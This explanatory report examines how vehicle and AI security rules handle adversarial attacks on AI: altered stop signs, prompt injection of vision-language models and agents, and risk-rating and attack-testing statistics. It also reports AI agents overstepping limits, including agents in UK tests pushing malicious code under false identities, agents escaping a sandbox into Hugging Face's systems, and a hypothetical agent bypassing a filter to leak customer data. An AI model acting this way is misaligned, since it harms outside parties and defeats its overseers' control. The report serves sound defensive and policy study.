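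The mitigations fit AI attacks less well than the threats do. A car can check the digital signature on a message from another vehicle, but it cannot verify a stop sign this way. Preventing unauthorised access to the car does not stop someone from putting a sticker on a public road. The annex does include one suitable measure, comparing data from different sources to reduce manipulation of sensor data. However, this measure appears beside the entries on falsified mileage and blocked monitoring, and only as something that "could" help.

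A manufacturer has to consider an attack even if Annex 5 omits it, because the risk assessment must include "any other relevant risk". If none of the listed mitigations is suitable, the manufacturer has to find another.

An altered sign seems to be a cybersecurity matter under R155, because the regulation's definition of cybersecurity covers the vehicle's functions, and sign recognition is one of them. The magnet example also shows that false physical input can count as an attack even when nobody touches the software. A manufacturer might object that the definition refers to protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that a sticker leaves the camera and computer working normally. It could argue about this with an authority for a long time.

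Governments can amend the list. In June 2023, they voted 35 to 0 to improve its examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). In April 2026, the UK proposed adding risks from companies that operate driverless services, because an attacker who broke into such a company could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. The UN cybersecurity group's September 2026 status report, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, covers vehicles built in several stages, the roles of approval authorities, separate approval of components, and software identification, none of which concerns what a car's cameras see.

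### Rating an attack on a road sign

R155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. Most of the industry uses ISO/SAE 21434, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's approval authority, notes that R155's requirements map closely to it. ISO/SAE (2021) describe it as a standard for engineering the electrical and electronic systems within road vehicles. Its procedure for listing attacks and rating their feasibility and harm is called threat analysis and risk assessment. For an altered stop sign, it works like this:

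1. The team names the asset, which is the car's reading of road signs, and the property that needs protection, which is integrity.
2. It describes the threat. Someone puts stickers on a stop sign to make the car read a speed limit.
3. It rates the damage. The car might cross the junction without stopping and hit another vehicle.
4. It works out the attack path, from studying a sign recogniser and searching for a pattern to printing the stickers and putting them up.
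5. It rates how feasible that path is.
6. It combines damage and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. It decides whether to avoid the risk by dropping the function, reduce it, share it (for example, by contract) or accept it.

Step 5 needs the most judgement. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that the rating runs from high, for an attack that takes little effort, to very low, for one that takes a great deal. One way to measure the effort is the attack-potential method, which adds up points for five factors. According to No Magic, a modelling software company, the points come from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security.

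On a commonly used scale, a total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table shows ratings for two ways of designing the stickers.

| Factor | With confidential knowledge of the car's software | With public information only |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
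| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 18 | 11 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High |

The black-box attack gets the higher rating because the attacker needs to know less about the software. Needing that knowledge lowers an attack's rating, since someone has to steal it or extract it from the car.

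That result depends on both attacks taking the same time. An attacker without the software may well need longer, and an attack that takes one to six months scores 17 points for time instead of 4. The black-box total then rises from 11 to 24, which lowers the feasibility rating from high to low. A difference of a few days around the one-month mark can therefore change the rating by two levels, and nobody can estimate the time that precisely for an attack that researchers are still developing.

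Once somebody publishes a pattern that works on the car, a person with no special skill could print it in an afternoon. The attack would then total 1 point, for the window of opportunity, and its feasibility would be rated high however much effort the original research took. R155 requires manufacturers to keep their assessments current, so a manufacturer that learns of such a pattern has to repeat the rating.

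The five factors don't include the chance that the attack works, which was low for the stickers that Wang's team tried on commercial cars. A low success rate may increase the time an attacker needs, but the method doesn't rate it separately. The standard also allows other ways of rating feasibility, which can give different results. One rates feasibility by how the attacker reaches the vehicle, from high for attacks over a network to very low for those that need physical access. Someone who puts stickers on a sign doesn't need to reach the car, so this attack is hard to place on that scale.

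### Adding the harm

Teams rate harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign, someone could die, so the safety impact is severe. If the car only displays signs to an attentive driver, the team may rate the impact as moderate.

Each company chooses how to combine impact with feasibility. For example, it might calculate the risk value as:

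R = 1 + I × F

The risk value is 1 + I × F, where I is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 for negligible, moderate, major or severe impact, and F is 0, 1, 1.5 or 2 for very low, low, medium or high feasibility. For the self-driving car, the white-box attack gets 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4, and the black-box attack gets 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the maximum. If the black-box attack takes more than a month, its feasibility is low and it gets 3. In the car that only displays signs, the quick black-box attack also gets 3, because the impact is moderate.

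The team can use the same method to check a defence. Suppose the car also stops wherever its stored map shows a stop sign. The attacker now has to alter the map as well, perhaps by breaking into the manufacturer's servers. If that step alone scores 20 points, the whole path has at most low feasibility, and the risk falls to 3. The defence covers only signs on the map, so the team has to rate temporary signs separately.

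### Hazards when nothing has broken

Carmakers also have safety standards, which deal with accidents rather than attacks. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. For example, a camera might miss a stop sign because the sun is low or a branch hides part of the sign. Engineers call protection against such hazards the safety of the intended functionality.

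ISO 21448 treats such a hazard as a weakness combined with a triggering condition. The weakness might be that the sign recogniser works only when most of the octagon is visible, and the trigger might be snow on its lower half. Engineers classify the situations a car can meet by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce known hazards by improving the car or restricting where it may drive itself, and use tests and road data to look for unknown ones. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver, but leaves cybersecurity threats to other documents.

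ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this safety work to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less formal agreement than a full standard. A company using it sets safety requirements for the AI component and its data, tests both, and uses the evidence to argue that the component is safe enough. For a sign recogniser, the data requirements might include photographs of faded, dirty and partly covered signs from every country where the car will be sold.

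ISO/PAS 8800 mainly covers errors and performance gaps. A dataset can represent ordinary roads very well and still contain no patterns designed by an attacker.

### Safety or security?

A car can miss a stop sign because the sign is rusty, because a child has put football stickers on it, or because someone has added a pattern computed to fool the car. In all three cases the camera works and the network is secure. The safety standard ISO 21448 covers the rust, and the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers the computed pattern. Safety engineers can treat the stickers as ordinary damage because the child did not mean to fool a car.

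Safety and security need different evidence. Suppose one in 10,000 arrangements of stickers makes a car miss a stop sign. If children put stickers at random on 1,000 signs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one sign has a harmful arrangement. A safety engineer might accept that risk. But an attacker would search for a harmful arrangement and use it at a busy junction, so the one-in-10,000 figure is almost no evidence that the car is secure.

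The calculated pattern is therefore a problem for both security and safety. The security team has to ask who could design it and how easily, and the safety team has to decide what the car should do when it can't trust a sign. Each team may leave the problem to the other, because ISO 21448 excludes cyber threats and Annex 5 of R155 doesn't name altered signs. One shared entry in the company's risk records, with a named person responsible, would prevent this. R155 already provides some basis for such cooperation, since it requires approval authorities to have staff who know automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, an earlier version of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples.

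The vehicle manufacturer is legally required to act first. It applies for the approval and must manage risks from its suppliers, so it can't just refer the authority to the company that made the camera. The supplier may be the only company able to retrain the sign recogniser, so the manufacturer needs a contract that obliges it to do so. Whoever maintains the road has to clean or replace the sign, but can't prevent someone from tampering with another one. The approval authority can require the manufacturer to fix protection that no longer works, and can ultimately withdraw the manufacturer's certificate.

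### Why two EU laws leave cars out

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist poisoning and adversarial examples, but it does not apply directly to AI safety components in type-approved vehicles. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those rules could extend Article 15's requirements to cars, but carmakers don't have to show compliance with it now. An in-car voice assistant that isn't a safety component still has to meet the Act's ordinary transparency duties.

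The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles too. IGARR's *MotorcyclesEU* (2025) explains that the EU had already made R155 mandatory for cars, so a second set of cybersecurity duties would overlap with R155. The Commission has since similarly excluded motorcycles. An app on the driver's phone is a separate product, so the vehicle exclusion does not automatically cover it.

This is reasonable for stolen passwords and insecure updates, which R155 treats in detail. It works less well for altered signs and poisoned training data, which R155 doesn't name. The AI Act names both kinds of attack but doesn't apply directly to the car.

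### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum approved two texts on automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries would recognise each other's type approvals.

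*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes both texts as formally adopted, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, no earlier than the end of January 2027.

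Under the new rules, a manufacturer proves safety mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system and monitor its vehicles in use. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the UN forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Authorities can still ask for demonstrations or further tests. The FIA, the international motoring federation, described the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

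The rules leave most of cybersecurity to R155, and AUTOCRYPT reports that they remain consistent with it. They do require the device that records data about automated driving to be protected against tampering. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on which security problems manufacturers should report. These would include any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's small computers. A sticker on a sign may not meet that description, since the control unit still works as programmed. If the car runs a stop sign as a result, the manufacturer would probably have to report that as a safety problem.

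The general safety goal may therefore be more useful against altered signs than the security provisions. According to AUTOCRYPT, an automated car has to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. A competent driver still recognises a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Researchers have published attacks that use altered signs since 2017, so a manufacturer would struggle to call them unforeseeable. An authority could ask for evidence about altered signs on these grounds without first deciding whether they are a safety or security issue.

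### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, where an authority must approve a vehicle before it is sold. No binding US safety standard covers cybersecurity. These standards must be specific and objective, which makes it hard to write one that requires a good cybersecurity process. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can act when a safety defect emerges, as with the Jeep recall.

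NHTSA also publishes voluntary cybersecurity guidance. In the 2022 edition, it asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, false lidar and radar signals, and inputs that make machine-learning systems detect things that are not there. R155's threat list leaves out these attacks.

The new global regulation will not change US law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to notify the UN forum if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the regulation into its own rules, though it may influence American regulators and manufacturers that sell in several markets.

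Chinese officials used R155 as the basis for a national standard, and in May 2022 they told a UN meeting that the lack of pass/fail criteria was a difficulty, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The resulting standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like R155, it requires a management system, but it also sets technical requirements and methods for testing them. These requirements concern external connections, communications, software updates and data, so they do not necessarily cover attacks on what the car's sensors detect.

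China has also published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

| | EU | United States | China |
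|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Authority approves the type | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Mandatory national standard |
| Main cybersecurity document | R155, binding | NHTSA guidance, voluntary | GB 44495, binding |
| Detailed test methods | Left to the authority and manufacturer | None required | Included |
| Altered road signs | Only as an "other relevant risk" | Named in the guidance | Outside the main technical headings |

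### Should authorities test altered signs?

In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, praises the UN's automated-driving rules for specifying outcomes without favouring a technology, and says this gives suppliers a clearer path to market. R155's drafters had a similar aim. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of them told a UN meeting that they wanted a systematic approach to managing security and did not intend to list every risk or prescribe solutions.

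There is a good technical argument for this. If a regulation fixed the sticker pattern for a test, developers could pass by training their sign recogniser on that pattern, and a different pattern could still fool the car. A camera test would also be unsuitable for a car that gets speed limits from a map. Repeated road tests are expensive, and 300 of them, as many as the attempts on the shop's chatbot, would cover only one pattern in one set of conditions.

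The argument for mandatory tests is that manufacturers control the evidence. The manufacturer estimates how long an attack takes, and that estimate can change the attack's rating from high to low. The authority concentrates its tests on the risks rated high. Two companies could assess the same attack differently and both get approval. A common test would let authorities compare their cars and find a weakness that neither company had looked for.

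A regulation could require a test with altered signs without publishing the patterns used on them. The approval authority could keep a changing collection of these signs, choose some at random for each approval, and drive the car past them at several speeds and in different light. It should record what the car does, because a misread sign is harmless if the car stops anyway. Wang's team ran a similar test in an empty car park, so an approval authority could run a basic version. The test would catch known weaknesses but could not prove that a car resists new ones.

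Even without a new test, governments could add altered signs to the list of threats in Annex 5. An authority must refuse approval if a manufacturer has not considered every threat on that list, so every manufacturer would at least have to document its reasoning about altered signs.

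## Attacks and failures that the categories do not fit

Even if governments added altered signs to Annex 5, a manufacturer could argue that a sign printed from scratch was not "altered". The signs instructing a vision-language model to proceed were printed from scratch, and they are also hard to place in NIST's taxonomy. The classification matters because testers use it to decide what to try and investigators use it to decide where to look.

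### A sign that is both picture and command

Burbano's team used signs that fit two of NIST's attack classes, evasion and indirect prompt injection. Changing only a sign's colour could make the attack succeed, as in an evasion attack. But GPT-4o also used a sign's wording to justify moving forward, which looks like prompt injection.

Even the taxonomy's first field, the type of system, is hard to fill in for a vision-language model in a self-driving car. The model is generative because it produces text, but the car uses it for a predictive task, choosing between stopping and going. If the carmaker treats the model as predictive AI, the attacker has testing data control and the attack is evasion (NISTAML.022). If the carmaker treats it as generative AI, the attacker has resource control and the attack is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015).

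A tester checking only for evasion would look at whether the model misidentifies obstacles. GPT-4o could pass that test, since it detected the risk of a collision but still output an instruction to go. If the tester checked only for injection, they might try hundreds of commands in plain black lettering and never discover that colour matters. The carmaker should record both identifiers, then vary the wording and the colours one at a time.

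In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues also discuss a jailbreak under evasion, in the chapter on predictive AI, although the target is a chatbot. The attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters, and the chatbot then gives harmful information that it would refuse to give if the word were spelled normally.

### Three weaknesses in one attack

Other attacks fit several categories because they have several steps. Suppose a carmaker uses an AI agent to answer drivers' fault reports, and the agent can search the company's technical logs.

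1. An attacker sends a fault report with a hidden instruction to include recent log entries in the reply. One entry contains a service technician's access token, which works like a temporary password.
2. The attacker uses the token to log in to the server that sends commands to cars.
3. The server should limit technicians to the cars booked into their own workshop, but a programming error lets them enter any car's number. The attacker can now unlock strangers' cars.

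Three teams might each record part of this attack. The AI team records an indirect prompt injection that leaked a few lines of a log. The team that manages accounts records a stolen token and cancels it. The software team records a missing check on the server. All three records are accurate, but a manager who reads them separately would see two minor problems and a bug that only employees could exploit.

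Each team may have accepted its own weakness because it assumed another part of the system was secure. The AI team expected some injections to succeed but thought the logs held nothing valuable. The accounts team thought only employees could read the logs. The software team gave the missing check a low priority because it thought only technicians could log in.

Severity scores can hide the connection too. On the industry's usual scale, a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a server over the network scores 9.8 out of 10 if the attacker needs no account, and 8.8 if they need an ordinary one. The lower score moves the flaw from "critical" to "high", and a company may allow more time to fix it. But in the carmaker's case, anyone who could send a fault report could obtain an account. Analysts can score a chain of flaws as a whole, but only if somebody notices that the flaws are connected.

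Separate records can also lead to the wrong response. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed why isolating one computer may not contain a compromised agent, which can reach many tools and services. The participants wanted more focus on withdrawing permissions and credentials. In this case, switching off the agent would not stop an attacker who already had the token.

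The carmaker needs one incident record that lists the steps in order and shows how each made the next possible. ATLAS suits this better than NIST's taxonomy because it describes attacks as sequences of techniques. The carmaker would still have to add the software flaw from another list.

### Why NIST leaves out the platform

The second and third steps in the carmaker's case fall outside NIST's taxonomy by design. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

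This division avoids duplicating work. A stolen token gives an attacker the same access whether the server runs an AI model or a payroll program, and security teams already have names and defences for that theft. If NIST created a second set of names for it, analysts would have to search two places for the same attack.

As a rough test, a step in an attack is conventional if it would still work with ordinary software in place of the AI. The steps that relied on the token and the missing check are conventional by this test. The hidden instruction is not, because an ordinary form would have stored the text without following it.

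The boundary between conventional cyber-attacks and attacks on AI is blurred when an attacker uses ordinary methods to corrupt a model. For example, an attacker might steal a programmer's password, take control of a model's training code, and use it to put a backdoor in the model. The theft then belongs in a conventional taxonomy and the backdoor in NIST's, although both are parts of the same attack.

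Because of this division, someone defending a whole product has to combine the lists. Vassilev and colleagues note that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model, but an identifier such as NISTAML.015 doesn't record those weaknesses. Their taxonomy also excludes design flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an attacker. A carmaker therefore needs the AI taxonomy, a conventional security taxonomy and its safety records. It also has to resolve the vehicle industry's own division between safety and security.

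Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network have proposed extending ATLAS and creating a database of AI vulnerabilities, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarizes responses to a NIST consultation. The database would resemble the public register that lists EchoLeak.

### What attackers have been seen doing

Most of the attacks behind NIST's categories came from researchers, whose methods can differ greatly from those of criminals. In the taxonomy's introduction, Vassilev and colleagues mention "well-known cases" in which altered images sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. Their later section on real-world evasion covers attacks on face recognition and on the detection of fraudulent web pages and malware, but none on vehicles.

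The face-recognition cases involved little computation. People tried to fool ID.me's checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs and fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud scheme.

Some of this is arguably not evasion. If a fake licence carried a photograph of the man wearing a wig, a system that matched his face to the photograph made no error. The deception was in the document, so even a model that recognised faces perfectly would have accepted him.

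The web-page case comes from *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, by Apruzzese and colleagues. Gradients are the calculations behind attacks like Eykholt's. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese's team found 100 adversarial examples among the 4,600 samples the detector was uncertain about, and none of the 100 relied on gradients.

The study is good evidence that attackers use simple methods, but weaker evidence that they never use advanced ones. The detector sent pages to human analysts only when it was uncertain. A well-designed attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the analysts would never have seen it. The 100 examples, about 2% of the sample, therefore can't show how common attacks are among all the pages the detector processed.

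Simple methods make sense for an attacker who can put up another fraudulent page in minutes. Similarly, a person who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or turn it round, without learning how to compute a pattern. A carmaker that tests only against published sticker patterns may overlook these methods. It should test against both, because covering or turning a sign is easier, while a computed pattern may be harder for other people to notice.

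For chatbots, the gap between research and practice is smaller. Both researchers and criminals can write an instruction in ordinary language and hide it on a web page. The main difference is that researchers have built injections into attacks that steal private data, while most of the planted text found on the public web was written for more modest purposes.

### When no attacker gives the order

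Everything in NIST's taxonomy starts with an attacker, but an AI agent can break into a system without one. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes July 2026 tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so the figure is not a failure rate for products on sale.

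On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on such events. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

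The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise human oversight of it or the limits its operator has set on its task. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. As the National Law Review explains, actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor therefore count as instructed. A near-miss is an event that does not become a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

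### Two leaks with the same damage

Suppose a software company is testing a coding agent on a copy of its customer database. The agent can read the web but must not send data outside the company. The records of 5,000 customers appear on a public website, and there are two possible causes.

In the first case, the agent looked up an error message and found a page where an attacker had hidden an instruction to upload the database. In the second case, the page was harmless, but the agent couldn't fix the error. It found a gap in the company's network filter and posted the database on a public forum to get help.

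| | Planted instruction | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed the upload | An attacker | Nobody |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, with privacy as the goal | No entry |
| October 2026 practices | Not a control incident | Control incident |
| Conventional definition | Security incident | Security incident |
| First question for investigators | What else did the attacker reach? | Would similar agents do the same? |

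Both are conventional security incidents. NIST's glossary definition of *security incident* covers anything that jeopardises the confidentiality of information or violates a security policy, whoever caused the harm. The 5,000 customers need the same warning in either case.

The separate label helps the company decide whether to restart the agent. After the second leak, blocking one web page would achieve nothing, and other agents built on the same model might act the same way. According to the National Law Review, the practices include pausing similar agents and checking, for example by replaying the incident, that the new controls would have caught it. The practices also include avoiding retraining that makes future misconduct harder to detect. For example, an agent penalised for visible uploads might learn to hide them better.

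Investigators may struggle to tell the two causes apart. The agent may have read thousands of pages, and the attacker may have since deleted the instruction. If the company did not save what the agent read, it might record an attack as a control incident because it found no attacker.

Incidents with mixed causes are even harder to classify. The attacker might plant text that requests only the upload of the database, and the agent might work out for itself how to get past the filter. Two careful investigators could then disagree about whether bypassing the filter was "uninstructed". It would be safer to classify each action separately and keep them all in one record.

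Mistakes by the operator raise a similar question. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real domain, so the model attacked the real site. The model was arguably following the testers' instructions, since they had told it to attack a target with that name, although nobody intended the result. In another case, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This case is much closer to the agencies' definition, and it also involved the kind of ordinary flaw that NIST's AI taxonomy leaves out.

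In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the decision to exclude prompt injection from control incidents. He also objects that the monitoring practice omits accounts and access tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. By his count, about half of the incidents AI companies had disclosed since July reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

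His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but his point about tokens is sound. In the carmaker's case, the server's login records would be the best evidence of the second step. The guidance does cover credentials to some extent. Its practices include revoking any that an agent has accessed, and ExecutiveGov notes that it refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. Leaving out prompt injection is also defensible in guidance for developers, who need to know whether an agent departed from its task without outside help. A company that only uses agents needs a plan for both causes and should not assume that the narrower definition covers everything that can go wrong.

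### A new name and plans for new guidance

The October practices use "super intelligence" for AI, as the executive order of 29 September requires. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, although the name suggests only the most powerful systems. That definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations towards goals set by people. A road-sign classifier is therefore "super intelligence" in a US government document, but the October practices are mainly about far more capable agents.

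The meaning may change again. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. If the new definition is narrower, records in an incident database may use the same term for different sets of systems.

NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop and sets out future work, mainly this update. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

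Part B would address a complaint from AI companies. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that current definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The definition in US law covers events that jeopardise information "without lawful authority". That definition is hard to apply to an agent that deletes thousands of orders with permissions its owner gave it.

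Parts A and B would be easier to use after an investigation than during one. When 5,000 records appear on a website, the company doesn't yet know whether an attacker was involved. If the two parts gave different instructions for the first hour, staff would have to guess which to follow. Using the same first steps in both parts, such as cutting off access and saving the evidence, would avoid this.

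Misuse poses a similar problem. In slides for the workshop, Sean McGregor sorted AI incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse, but noted that misuse is also a security incident when a user gets a hosted model to answer a request it is not supposed to answer. NIST's taxonomy makes much the same distinction by counting misuse only when someone defeats a technical restriction.

### How quickly the documents change

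SP 800-61 has changed slowly. Its editions date from 2004, 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*), so the last gap was 13 years. The roadmap in Internal Report 8621 sets no deadlines for the next update.

NIST revises the attack taxonomy faster. It published the second edition about 14 months after the first, and a draft successor about 20 months after that. Attackers can still go through several methods in that time. Less than six months after researchers told Google about the calendar attack on Gemini, one of them reported a way past its newer defences. At that pace, attackers could get past new defences three times between the second edition and the draft.

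Many new attacks do not need a new category, however. EchoLeak and the notification attack on Gemini are both indirect prompt injection, which was already in the first edition. A company could classify them as soon as it learned of them, even though neither edition explained how to stop them. The slow pace matters more when something new does not fit, as with agents that cause harm without an attacker. Agencies can respond quickly, as they did when they published the October practices about three months after AI companies began disclosing the summer's incidents. But the practices are voluntary and build on existing guidance, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

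Frequent changes would also make records harder to compare. In the second edition, NIST restructured the section on generative AI, and companies that had classified incidents under the old headings had to check them again. MITRE's monthly releases of ATLAS keep up with attacks better, but two companies may be using different versions.

Vassilev and colleagues offer the taxonomy as "a starting point", do not claim that it is exhaustive, and say that NIST intends to update it. They also had to work from published research, which documents attacks on a single model much better than attacks on whole products. This is a fair answer to complaints about missing attacks, but it does not excuse a customer or software vendor who treats the index as a complete checklist. A longer index would not solve the carmaker's problem either, because three correct identifiers still would not show that a fault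 report had unlocked a stranger's car.

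## Why meeting a standard does not show that a system resists attack

A carmaker can classify an attack correctly, choose a suitable control and pass an audit, but the attack may still work on its cars. Auditors mostly check whether the company met the standard's requirements, which is easier than establishing whether an attacker would fail.

If the online shop says that its chatbot is secure against planted reviews, it could mean three things. Staff may have followed a process, such as analysing threats before launch. A control may exist, such as a rule that switches off the order tools while a review is in the model's input. Or the control may stop a specified attacker, such as someone who knows the rule and can post 1,000 reviews. Documents can support the claim about the process, and an inspection of the live shop can support the claim about the control, but supporting the claim about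 the attacker requires attacking the chatbot.

### What an audit can support

An audit against EN 304 223 mainly supports claims about processes and controls. ETSI requires developers to test the models and systems they release as part of a security assessment. It also requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they plan to use. An auditor can confirm that these tests took place, but a company that recorded a 30% attack success rate could still argue that it met both provisions, because neither contains a pass mark. ETSI recommends, but does not require, security testing after a major update, so the results may also come from an older version of the model.

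The R155 management-system certificate is likewise evidence about how a carmaker works rather than about any particular car. Type approval adds checks on a vehicle, but they cover only a sample of its protective measures.

| Evidence | Process followed | Control exists | Control stops a stated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit against EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes, for the controls inspected | Only if the company and auditor agree on an attack test |
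| R155 management-system certificate | Yes | Not on a particular car | No |
| R155 type approval | Yes | Yes, for the sample checked | Only for attacks in the authority's tests |
| Attack test with a stated attacker | No | Partly | Yes, within the limits of the test |

### NIST's agent-hijacking test

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the result of an attack test can depend heavily on which attacks the testers try. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, whose developers had found this model to be among the best at resisting hijacking. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task from its user and came across a planted instruction to do something harmful.

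The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office workspace. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks that the testers had held back. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings, although the testers had not designed them for those. A company that tested the same model with only the published attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about seven.

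CAISI also looked separately at five attack tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program. On average, 57% of single attempts succeeded, but the rates varied widely by task. Running the program had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks, so a company could learn more from that task's rate than from the average.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of working, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, and the rate would be close to 100%. The 80% rate suggests that some attacks kept failing while others worked nearly every time.

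### What 300 failed attacks prove

The shop's testers made 300 attempts without a success, which put the true success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, if the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.99% per attempt. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the rate would have to be about 0.005% or lower, and testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success to show that.

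The bound also applies only to the set of attacks the testers chose from. Suppose one wording in 200 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, and 300 random choices would miss the working one 22% of the time, but an attacker who finds it succeeds every time. If nobody has thought of that wording yet, it is not in the testers' set, and repeating the old wordings would never reveal it. The bound therefore does not cover a new kind of attack, and the shop has to test again when one appears.

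A model that resists an attack in one setting may also fail to resist it in another. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment, which puts the upper bound on its success rate there at about 1.5%. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

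The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against a newer Claude model in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used, the 95% upper bound on the rate of successful attacks would be about 2.3%. They are probably not a random sample, because people wrote them as a test, so the result is encouraging but does not justify the headline.

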